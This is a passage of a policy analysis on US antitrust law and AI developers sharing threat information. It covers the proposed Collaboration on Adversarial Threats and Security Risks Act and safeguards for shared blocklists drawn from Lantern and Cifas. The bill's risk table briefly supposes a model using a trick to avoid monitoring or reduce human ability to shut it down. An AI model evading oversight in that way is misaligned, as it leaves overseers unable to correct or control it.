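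On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain, and they were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). ICLE, a law and economics research centre, asked them in its comments to restore the 20% safety zone and add a safe harbour for sharing cyber threat intelligence. A safe harbour protects defined conduct if the companies meet stated conditions. No replacement guidance has appeared yet. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

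Developers who want an answer now can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department can say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. A favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions and doesn't stop private lawsuits, but it would be useful evidence of good faith.

Another existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Participants who notify the government can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. Felstead thinks this law would probably cover joint design of safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks. Just Security argues that the process generally doesn't suit fast, informal cooperation. That is a fair objection to relying on the law for an urgent warning, but the Forum's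 standing work on evaluations might qualify. The law doesn't protect agreements that restrict whom participants serve, so it wouldn't protect a joint ban.

### Does legal doubt stop useful sharing?

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters cooperation because a company's lawyers may see an investigation as too costly to risk. He concedes that it isn't clear genuine safety work would break the law, and he thinks courts would probably uphold most of it under the rule of reason. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much cooperation the companies have given up.

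In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI similarly predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers would probably not allow "any significant cooperation or communication" between ordinary employees of competing developers. Just Security adds that some developers' employees say the same in private. The agencies also acknowledged in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because of legal advice, so the concern isn't new or peculiar to AI.

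The best direct evidence is Meserole's testimony about distillation. He knows the discussions, but the caution he described was about accusing competitors, where lawyers have most reason to be careful. His testimony doesn't show that Forum members were equally reluctant to exchange jailbreaks, and they did exchange some.

The prediction that lawyers would block any significant cooperation looks too strong. The Forum announced its agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, as Felstead describes. Lawyers may still have slowed or limited this cooperation, since the agreement took about a year to prepare and the tests didn't include unreleased models.

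The lapses of the 2015 Act were a rough natural experiment. If companies share mainly because the Act protects them, sharing should have fallen when it lapsed. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from expanding.

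Daniel's group already had contracts and working relationships, and its members may have expected Congress to restore the protection, so its experience is weak evidence about a start-up considering its first exchange. Still, his account suggests that legal doubt deters newcomers more than it deters established partners. If the same is true of AI, the smaller developers that the Forum leaves out would benefit most from clear guidance. Daniel thinks the present Act could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add definitions for threats such as distillation.

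Nobody seems to have asked for a business review letter on AI safety cooperation, which is another reason for doubt. Felstead suggests that developers fear an inconclusive reply that would leave them worse off. Just Security points out that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. But the Forum's agreement is a standing arrangement that has operated for more than 20 months. Its members have had plenty of time to submit the text, and they probably would have if antitrust worries were the main obstacle.

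Limited sharing has other explanations besides competition law. Just Security accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part, and a developer may not want to reveal its weaknesses to a rival. Competition law also gives a convenient excuse to a company that would rather not cooperate. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

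Competition law is also meant to deter some exchanges. The public loses a useful warning when a lawyer stops engineers from sending a jailbreak to a competitor, but stopping several developers from agreeing how to keep out a cheaper rival is a proper use of the law, as it was against the lumber dealers. The Forum could make its case much stronger by having members record which exchanges their lawyers blocked and why, and publishing the totals under the three categories of its agreement. Many blocked warnings about vulnerabilities would be good evidence for clearer protection. If nearly all the blocked exchanges concerned distillation, Congress would mainly be deciding whether American developers may act together against their competitors.

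## Judging the proposed antitrust exemption

A bill before Congress would let American developers act together in some of these cases. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the Senate as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the House version, H.R. 9914, the same day.

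The bill contains two exemptions from antitrust law. One lets competitors exchange information about certain AI risks, and the other lets them agree to delay or limit AI to reduce those risks. The first is fairly modest, but the second is much broader and might permit shared bans, even though the sponsors say these would stay illegal.

### The six covered risks

Both exemptions apply only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill lists six. The examples in the right-hand column are made up.

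| Covered risk | Something a developer might share |
|---|---|
| A "covered nation", or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Accounts that a foreign military laboratory uses to distil a model |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Details of a user who keeps asking how to make a virus more infectious |
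| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health and safety | A method of attacking software that runs power grids |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, restrict it or shut it down | A trick that a model used to avoid monitoring |
| AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above | Test results on a model that can do AI research |
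| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above, or that benefits a covered nation or an entity it owns, controls or directs | Signs that someone is using stolen access keys |

The covered nations are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

The new bill would plainly protect a warning about someone who wants to make a virus more infectious, whereas the 2015 cybersecurity law probably doesn't. But the bill's list of six risks leaves out much of what developers ban people for. The scammers in Cambodia whom OpenAI reported to its partners were cheating individuals, which isn't on the list, so OpenAI would have to rely on existing law for that kind of tip.

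The bill treats distillation differently depending on who does it. "Unauthorized access" includes systematic querying designed to distil a model, and if this benefits a company that China controls, the sixth risk applies even if the resulting model is harmless. When an American start-up sends the same queries, the risk applies only if they create a substantial danger, such as help with a weapon. Distilling a translation model would count as a security risk if a state-controlled Chinese company did it, but not if an American company did. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

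The definition of unauthorised access is also circular. It "means unauthorized access or use", without specifying who does the authorising. The authoriser will often be the developer, through its terms of service, so a developer might be able to widen the definition by changing its terms.

However, this part of the bill covers a Chinese company only if China owns, controls or directs it. To use it against Moonshot, developers would need evidence of state control, which is more than Anthropic requires before refusing to serve a company. Without that evidence, they would have to show that Moonshot's access created a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

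### Exchanging information

Subsection (a)(1) allows two or more "non-Federal entities" to exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. The term covers more than AI developers, so hospitals and cloud companies could also take part. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff.

The subsection does not distinguish between methods and names. A developer could share a suspect's email address under the same conditions as a jailbreak, and would not have to notify the government of either. The bill also lacks the 2015 law's requirement that companies remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat before sharing. Both texts include a sentence withholding permission for boycotts and exchanges of price information, but only the 2015 law's version also covers customer lists.

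The main safeguard is that companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. "Exclusive" is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have other purposes.

Suppose Anthropic sends its competitors a list of accounts that it links to a state-controlled Chinese developer. A plaintiff would quote Anthropic's own commercial complaints about distillation and argue that protecting revenue was a substantial part of the purpose. Anthropic would reply that the bill treats this kind of distillation as a security risk, and that any commercial benefit was a side effect. A judge would have difficulty deciding whether the commercial benefit was a purpose or a side effect, because security and revenue would both be reasons to share the list. Internal emails would probably matter more than public statements.

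The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company relying on it has to prove that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose, by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not). Putting the burden on the company is sensible, because it has the records and the plaintiff usually doesn't.

Relying on evidence of motive also makes the exemption less useful to cautious companies. Their lawyers may mainly fear a long and expensive case, as Felstead suggests, and such a defence may not end the case early. A company might win only after two years of handing over documents. That seems a reasonable burden in return for an exemption from antitrust law, but it means the bill would reduce legal doubt less than its supporters expect.

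Recipients must also use the information for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill doesn't define these controls, but keeping tips away from sales staff and logging who opens them would be obvious steps. A company that passed a competitor's tip about a customer to its own sales team would risk losing its exemption.

### Agreeing to limit AI

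Subsection (a)(2) goes further and lets companies coordinate or "enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. The same tests of good faith and exclusive purpose apply.

The companies must first send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the proposed restriction. The bill doesn't require the department to approve the restriction or reply to the notice, and it sets no waiting period, so the companies could start the same day they send it.

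The public would not see the notice, because the bill exempts it from freedom-of-information requests and lets the government use it only in connection with injunctions (court orders to stop an activity). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a notice might describe an unfixed flaw, but the bill hides the whole document, including the names of the companies and the existence of the agreement.

The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against conduct that breaks antitrust law. The exemption does not protect the companies if they fail to prove their purpose and good faith, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is likely to increase covered security risks overall. A joint limit that honestly aims at security would therefore stay exempt even if it greatly damaged competition, unless it also made AI less secure.

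This exemption would clearly cover some agreements on what models refuse. Suppose the largest developers agreed that none of their models would answer certain questions about viruses. Such a binding common rule is legally risky today, but it would also limit the use of AI in order to reduce the risk of biological weapons. Under the bill, the developers could adopt it after sending a confidential notice. If they proved good faith and an exclusive security purpose, a vaccine researcher whom every model refused would have no antitrust claim.

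### Would a shared ban be legal?

Suppose five developers agree that whenever one of them bans someone for seeking help with a biological weapon, the other four will ban that person too. They send the required notice. One of them then wrongly bans a virologist, so the other four do too.

The information-sharing exemption in subsection (a)(1) does not protect this agreement. It covers exchanging information, and the bill adds that it "shall not be construed to permit" boycotting. But the bill has no similar restriction on subsection (a)(2), which lets companies agree to limit the "use" of AI.

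Read broadly, subsection (a)(2) permits the shared ban, because banning someone limits their use of AI and the purpose is to reduce a covered risk. Courts usually presume that lawmakers who mention one provision and leave out its neighbour did so deliberately. But there is also an innocent reason to leave out a prohibition on boycotts, since an agreement to withhold a product can itself count as a boycott and the prohibition might have cancelled much of the permission to make joint limits.

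Subsection (a)(2) can also be read more narrowly, as covering limits on AI systems but not on particular customers. It lists "use" alongside release, training, testing and other things done to a model. The notice must describe a "coordinated delay or limitation", a phrase that doesn't naturally describe a list of banned people. Courts also tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

The sponsors' descriptions support this reading. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists boycotts under "What Stays Illegal" without distinguishing between the exemptions. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says the bill "explicitly prohibits" boycotts "or any other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to legitimate AI security". The final qualifier leaves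 some doubt about whether the bill prohibits security-related boycotts. A court would give the bill's text much more weight than a press release.

The narrow reading is probably slightly better for an agreement to ban named people, but developers could get around it by wording the agreement differently. For example, they might agree to offer advanced biology features only to customers in good standing with every member. That sounds like a limit on how people may use a model, but it would exclude the same virologist.

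Subsection (a)(2) also covers limits on development and training, so on the broad reading, several cloud companies could agree not to rent computers to a particular AI developer. They would have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, which would be hard if they sold competing models. Still, such an agreement could hurt a rival more than a ban from every chatbot would.

Under either reading, the bill doesn't require companies to notify the virologist, let her respond or appeal, or correct a mistake they have passed on. It also doesn't make the companies' protection depend on whether an accusation is true. If the broad reading is right and the developers prove that they sincerely wanted to prevent an attack, she loses her antitrust case even though she is innocent.

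Keeping the notice secret makes this worse. To sue, she needs some evidence of an agreement, beyond the bans themselves. The notice would be the best evidence, but she can't request it from the government. She might obtain the companies' copy later if a court lets her case proceed. However, the bill preserves private lawsuits over conduct that it doesn't exempt, and it exempts companies only from antitrust law, so claims under privacy or defamation law would remain possible.

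Adding subsection (a)(2) to the sentence on boycotting would close the gap but might leave companies unsure whether they could agree on any joint limits at all. Congress could instead specify that a limit on use must apply to all customers alike, and that each company must decide for itself whether to refuse a particular person. A requirement to disclose that each agreement exists, though not its technical details, would also help.

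### How the text changed, and the defence bill

The sponsors had already tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill in June, when Latta offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The separate bill that appeared in July has wording on joint limits that is more generous to companies than the amendment's.

| | Amendment of 18 June | Bill of 23 July |
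|---|---|---|
| What companies may do to limit AI | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate their strategies | Coordinate or enter into agreements |
| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who may seek an injunction | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| What overrides the exemption | Either agency determines that the companies lack good faith or are unreasonably harming competition | In an injunction case, the companies fail to prove their defence, or the Attorney General shows that security risks would increase |
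| Where the sentence on boycotting applies | Information-sharing only | Information-sharing only |

The June version let two agencies intervene when a sincere security measure did too much harm to competition. The July version dropped both the FTC and that ground for intervening. Some other changes narrowed the bill. For example, the July text no longer counts damage to "national economic security" among the harms from an attack on infrastructure.

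The Congressional Record shows that Schiff and Banks filed their own version on 13 July 2026. It had already removed the FTC from the notice requirement, but it still covered only exchanges of information to coordinate strategies, so the words "enter into agreements" were added in the last ten days before the separate bill. All three versions included the limited sentence on boycotting, which makes a simple slip less likely, although drafters also copy old text without rethinking it.

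The Senate ordered the July amendment to lie on the table, and it will stay there until someone calls it up. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the final law will include any exemption.

The separate bills have made little visible progress. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists the House bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. PRIA's tracker page lists the Senate bill only as introduced. Both pages date from late August, and no later amended text or vote on either bill has been found.

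### Supporters and opponents

The bill has unusually broad support. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names 14 endorsing organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share warnings about security threats. Google is the only Frontier Model Forum member among them. Banks' office also quotes supporters at the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and American Compass, three conservative or free-market groups that often disagree about how to regulate big companies.

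Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, makes one of the better arguments for the bill. If companies can coordinate on threats without legal risk, he says, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". An exemption would test whether antitrust law is holding them back. If the Forum's members still avoided discussing distillation a year after the bill passed, they would need another explanation. But the test would work only if outsiders could find out what the companies had shared, and the bill requires no public reporting.

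In its statement, Google also welcomes the chance to collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Both are ordinary parts of safety work, but a shared benchmark for refusals could make models more alike.

Most of the opposition is about coordinating to slow AI development, not about sharing threat information. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said a week later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is understandable, because a company that helps write the rules and can also coordinate with its rivals has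 two ways to keep out new competitors.

The administration's "moat-digging" remark was also aimed at the exemption request, which AI companies had taken to both Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026). They would still let companies hold safety talks, but under a different structure.

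The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found little enthusiasm for an exemption among its panel of antitrust experts. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that agency guidance would help. One expert was open to either guidance or an exemption, and another wanted the government to regulate AI directly because he or she thought developers had the wrong incentives.

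The panel objected partly because Congress might write rules that new technology soon makes obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance. That flexibility is also a disadvantage for companies, as they found when the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines without replacing them.

These critics and the bill's supporters are mostly arguing about different exemptions. Ferguson, the administration and the Chamber's experts were discussing joint slowdowns, which subsection (a)(2) would cover. Most of the supporters' statements are about sharing warnings, which subsection (a)(1) would cover. Congress could pass the information-sharing exemption without the one for joint limits. Developers would then have clearer protection for exchanging jailbreaks and evidence about attackers. Most of the doubt about shared bans would also disappear, because the remaining exemption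 expressly doesn't permit boycotts.

That version would still let companies exchange names without removing irrelevant personal information, and it would still treat distillation unevenly. But both problems are much easier to fix than a secret agreement to limit what people can do with AI.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Some customers have already gone to court over pacing the frontier, a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced models. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust suit in September accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit isn't about blocklists, and an accusation doesn't prove that the companies agreed on anything.

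The case still matters for threat-sharing because three of the four defendants belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If it proceeds, the plaintiffs will probably ask for messages between the companies, and a judge may have to decide whether safety discussions at the Forum are relevant. Lawyers who expect outsiders to read those messages may become more cautious about exchanges unrelated to a slowdown.

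The case could also clarify what counts as an agreement when executives publicly call for the same thing. Asking the government for permission to coordinate is lawful, and the companies can argue that they would have had little reason to ask if they were already coordinating. The plaintiffs will presumably look for private commitments. A user who suspects a shared ban would also need evidence of a private agreement, but would have less to start from because companies don't usually announce bans.

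The proposed bill probably would not protect the defendants even if Congress passed it now, because companies must send their notice before they start limiting AI. It might protect a later agreement of the same kind.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could face similar questions if its rules require members to refuse the same requests. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure". She was responding to a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, ABC News reported in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

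## Building in independent decisions, notice, appeal and audit

The bill before Congress would not require developers to notify someone they ban based on a competitor's report, but developers could write that duty into their own agreement. Companies in other fields already share lists of suspects under such rules, and AI developers could copy much of what works.

A made-up entry shows the choices. A developer notices an account asking its model for code that would lock a hospital's files until someone pays. The hospital hired the account's owner, a freelance security tester, to attack its systems, but nobody at the developer knows that.

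### Lantern, the closest working model

In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, launched Lantern, a programme that technology companies use to warn each other about the sexual exploitation of children. Unlike GIFCT's database, Lantern holds details about people. Members uploaded 296,336 "signals", or indicators, in 2024, and about 53,000 were account details such as usernames and email addresses, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

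To join, a company must have staff who can review signals by hand, and it must sign a legal agreement with the other members. It must check each signal before uploading it and state the type of abuse, how severe the violation was, and whether it has reviewed the case. Recipients must vet a signal against their own policies before acting on it, and every member must let its users appeal. Members also complete training, a legal compliance survey and a data protection assessment each year. In 2024, 25 of the 26 members passed this annual review and the other had to leave, so the review has some force even though the survey relies on companies' own answers.

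In 2025, 31 companies shared nearly a million signals, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. The year before, companies reported action against 102,082 accounts from less than a third as many signals. The Tech Coalition's summary doesn't explain the drop. Members may have shared fewer account details in 2025, or worked through a backlog in 2024. Either way, these totals don't show how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people.

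The Tech Coalition had commissioned an outside review, BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023). BSR warned that signals lose context when they move between companies, and that someone could lose accounts on several platforms because of one unsubstantiated signal. It found that most participants reviewed signals by hand but that others might act on them automatically. A person listed by mistake would have to appeal to each company separately. BSR foresaw these risks but had not counted any resulting harms.

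BSR recommended publishing the number of unsubstantiated signals and the number of wrongful account removals. The 2024 report gives neither number. It counts 21,504 signals that members removed, but doesn't separate signals that had expired from those that members decided didn't belong.

Lantern's task is also easier than the one AI developers would face, because its purpose is narrow and most of what it covers is a crime nearly everywhere. Even so, BSR worried about vague categories such as grooming, and "misuse of AI" is much vaguer. People have accused gay and transgender users of grooming for discussing their identity.

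### Grading the evidence

A classifier flags the tester's request, and an investigator reads the conversation. The developer could warn other developers immediately, which might matter if an attack is under way, or investigate further, which would catch more mistakes. It can do some of both if it labels the warning with the strength of the evidence and that label limits what recipients may do.

Cifas, a British non-profit organisation, works roughly this way. Banks, lenders and other companies use it to share suspected fraud, and they recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, according to *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Its *National Fraud Database Principles* require reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a financial crime, with evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous". The conduct must also fit a defined type of case. Usually, the reporting company must already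 have refused or ended its own service because of the fraud, so it can't warn others about a customer it continues to serve.

Weaker information can go to a separate Intelligence Service. Members may use it to decide what to investigate, but Cifas forbids them to use it to help justify refusing or withdrawing a service.

AI developers could call these two grades "leads" and "findings". One alarming conversation, with no sign of a victim, would make the tester a lead. If she had uploaded files stolen from a second hospital, that would support a finding. The Frontier Model Forum's "potential threat actors" would presumably start as leads.

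Grading entries as leads or findings won't prevent every mistake. An investigator who wants others to act may call a lead a finding, and a reviewer who has read a lead may interpret ambiguous logs as evidence of guilt. An auditor should be suspicious if nearly all entries are submitted as findings, or if many have the same explanation word for word.

The standard can also weaken over time. Chambers and Partners' *Blacklisted* (2022) quotes an older version of Cifas' rules, which required members to have strong enough evidence to confidently report the person to the police. The current summary of the principles omits that wording.

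### Sharing with an expiry date

The developer must now decide what to send and to whom. A useful entry would give the account's email address, what the account did and when, the grade of evidence, an expiry date and a reference number. If the account's owner may be a victim, as when hackers use stolen access keys, the entry should say so. Cifas requires its members to distinguish clearly between innocent people and suspects.

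Sending the entry to every member protects more companies, but it could also lead more of them to ban the tester. Since 2024, Lantern's members have been able to send a signal only to selected partners. In one trial, a company noticed offenders telling people to contact them under particular usernames on another service. It sent the usernames it had confirmed to the company running that service, which investigated and acted against 73.5% of them.

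A long expiry period helps catch an attacker who waits before trying again, but a short one limits the damage from a mistake. Cifas can hold fraud entries for up to six years. Entries that protect a possible victim end sooner, after at most 13 months according to an investigator in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5989298*. For AI developers, a sensible starting point might be 30 days for a lead and a year for a finding, with less for network addresses, which are quickly reassigned.

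Expiry dates fail if they apply only to the central list. A recipient may have copied the tester's address into its own detection system, where it will keep matching after the original entry expires. The agreement should therefore apply expiry dates to copies too, and should require new evidence to renew an entry.

### The recipient's own decision

A second developer finds that the tester is its customer too. Her questions are about the same kind of software flaw, which either an attacker or someone paid to test a hospital's defences might ask about. The developer could watch the account, limit its access to hacking-related features, ask her to explain, or ban her. Asking her would probably clear her quickly, because she has a contract with the hospital, but it would also alert a real attacker. If the developer has only a lead, watching the account is enough. If it finds worrying evidence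 of its own, it could restrict those features while it asks her to explain, and leave the rest of her account alone.

Cifas' undated leaflet *Information for Consumers* states that a member "must not simply reject" someone because of a match and has to investigate further. Under Cifas' current principles, which are less definite, members should interpret the data proportionately and according to their own appetite for risk. AI developers would do better to adopt the leaflet's rule. The Forum's published list of permitted uses doesn't settle how much checking a recipient must do.

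How recipients use signals can vary a great deal. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* reports that when Lantern tried sharing with payment companies, 1,935 signals helped to trigger 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals. Neither this figure nor the 73.5% from the username trial is an accuracy rate. The person flagged may not have been a customer of the payment company, and the Tech Coalition had found it hard to give these companies enough context to investigate.

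A reviewer who knows the accusation tends to look for evidence that supports it. The company receiving the tips could ask a second reviewer to judge a random sample of the accounts without seeing the tips. If the two reviewers often disagree, the tips are influencing decisions more than the company's own evidence does. Never having rejected a tip would also be a bad sign.

### Telling the person

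The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 has a useful rule for this step. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. It must also explain that the agency didn't make the decision, and that the person can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. Someone refused because their report listed another person's debts then knows which agency to contact.

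Cifas' members send no notice when they list someone. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003511* describes the case of a woman it calls Ms H. She fell behind on payments to Freemans, a catalogue retailer, and called in May 2025 to arrange a payment plan. An adviser wrongly told her that Freemans had sold the debt. Freemans reported her for fraud. She learned of it in June, when her employer began disciplinary proceedings, and she was later dismissed.

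The ombudsman decided that money trouble was not fraud, told Freemans to remove the entry and awarded Ms H £1,500. The ombudsman could not be sure that the entry alone had caused Ms H to lose her job. She also accepted the reason for not notifying Ms H, which was that a notice "would defeat the object" of preventing fraud.

That is a serious objection for AI developers too. An attacker who learns that one company has reported him can change his email address before the others look for him. But the objection is weaker once a company has closed his account, because he already knows that it found him and would learn from a notice only that other companies may know about him too.

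Developers could therefore delay notice instead of abandoning it. The developer that shares an entry might wait up to 30 days before giving notice, so that recipients have time to check their logs. A longer delay would need a written reason and approval from someone outside the investigating team. If nearly every case gets an extension, the developer has in effect stopped giving notice.

A notice could also expose detection methods, for example by quoting the prompt that set off a classifier, but it can leave such details out. The company could tell the tester that it restricted her account over requests about ransomware in March, that another company contributed information, and that she can appeal under a reference number. That is enough for her to send the hospital's contract. A central body could forward her appeal without revealing the source.

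### An appeal that reaches the source

Someone who disputes a Cifas entry first complains to the company that made it. If that fails, Cifas reviews the dispute itself, and the person can also go to the data protection regulator. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* explains that the ombudsman can examine complaints about a financial company that filed an entry, but not about the fraud prevention agency. The company has 15 working days to give a final answer or explain that it needs longer, in which case it must answer within 35 days.

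Ms H's case shows why the process shouldn't end with the company that made the accusation. Freemans rejected her complaint and kept defending the entry after the ombudsman's investigator sided with her. She succeeded because someone outside the company could listen to the recorded calls.

An outside reviewer could do the same for AI developers. The reviewer would read the relevant conversations at both companies under a duty of secrecy, and the developers would agree in advance to follow the decision. The tester could then challenge evidence that the companies won't show her. Harold Silver had no comparable chance when the New York Stock Exchange cut off his telephone lines.

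British courts have long used a similar arrangement in terrorism cases. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the secret evidence and argue for the suspect, but they generally can't discuss it with the suspect, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must know enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions. AI developers should adopt the same minimum, because even a reviewer who has read everything can't guess that a hospital hired the tester.

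### Correcting every copy

The first developer sees the contract and restores the tester's account. The companies that received the entry still have it.

In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. This keeps one member from deleting another's valid warning, but someone who wins an appeal at another company still depends on the uploader to remove the signal. GIFCT's feedback tool has the same weakness, since other members can only record disagreement. AI developers could have the central body mark a disputed entry for all members and suspend its use until the company that submitted it responds.

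American credit law requires a credit reporting agency to investigate a dispute, normally within 30 days, and delete information that it can't verify. AI developers should copy that rule, because they delete conversation logs, and an accusation shouldn't stay on a shared blocklist after the original evidence is gone.

The central body would need to record who received each entry so that it could send them all the correction. Recipients should confirm that they have deleted the entry and reconsidered any decision that relied on it. To limit the competition risk, they shouldn't report whether they had banned the tester.

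After a member removes a Lantern signal, the Tech Coalition keeps only its type and the date of removal. This protects the privacy of the person flagged, but an auditor can't later find out whether the signal was wrong or had merely expired. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a sealed record of why the signal was removed for perhaps two years, open only to the auditor and the person flagged.

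### Which duties already bind AI developers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably covers very little of what AI developers do now. It excludes a company's report of its own dealings with a customer, so a tip from one developer directly to another would normally fall outside it. A central body that regularly compiled information about individuals would be more likely to be covered, since the Act can apply to non-profit cooperatives. Much would depend on whether members used the information to decide whom to serve. How the Act applies to AI developers appears to be untested.

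The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more widely, covering developers anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. A company needs a legal ground for sharing a suspect's details. Preventing fraud can qualify as a "legitimate interest" if the person's own interests don't outweigh it. Private companies may generally process data on criminal offences only where a specific law allows it, and countries differ on when a mere suspicion counts as such data. A developer takes less legal risk by reporting that an account asked for ransomware than by calling its owner a criminal, though careful wording won't resolve every case.

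The GDPR also requires several of the steps above. A company that receives personal data from someone else must normally tell the person within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, so notice can sometimes be delayed. People can ask for their data and have errors corrected, and the company must pass corrections on to recipients unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a developer may be responsible for an automated decision if its automated flag largely determines a competitor's ban.

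The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users reasons when they suspend an account over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also offer a free complaints process that isn't fully automated. It is less clear whether these rules help banned chatbot users. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

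Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function will face risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reporting. But the Digital Services Act's rules on giving reasons for decisions and handling complaints refer to hosting services and platforms, not search engines. ChatGPT might count as a host for some of what users store or publish on it, but the designation doesn't establish that. For now, a European who suspects that developers have shared a ban on them will probably learn more from a GDPR request than from the Act.

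### Paying for review

Careful review takes skilled people away from catching attackers. How much time it takes depends mostly on how many entries members share. If six developers share 1,000 entries about accounts in a year, and each of the five recipients spends two hours on every entry, the reviews take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff across the group. Companies that can already handle appeals on the scale Anthropic reports could staff that. With 100,000 entries, the group would need about 600 reviewers and members would be tempted to automate the work, which is a good reason to share only serious cases.

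Small companies would find even a few reviewers expensive. BSR suggested that the Tech Coalition assign a member of its own staff to help them during their first year. An AI body could do the same, or it could share attack methods, but not names, with companies that can't review accusations.

Short blocks need less process. If a developer blocks one risky feature for up to 72 hours, tells no other company and lifts the block automatically, a brief notice and a quick way to object should be enough. A company could abuse this lighter process by renewing the block every three days, so a second block within a month should trigger the full procedure.

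### What an auditor could ask for

BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition look into third-party audits of Lantern. The explanation beneath that recommendation is about how viewers report content on Twitch, apparently left over from another assessment, so it doesn't help with designing an audit. AI developers could start with the following measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
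|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation | Share of matched accounts for which the recipient found evidence of its own | Many bans without such evidence, or confirmation of almost every tip |
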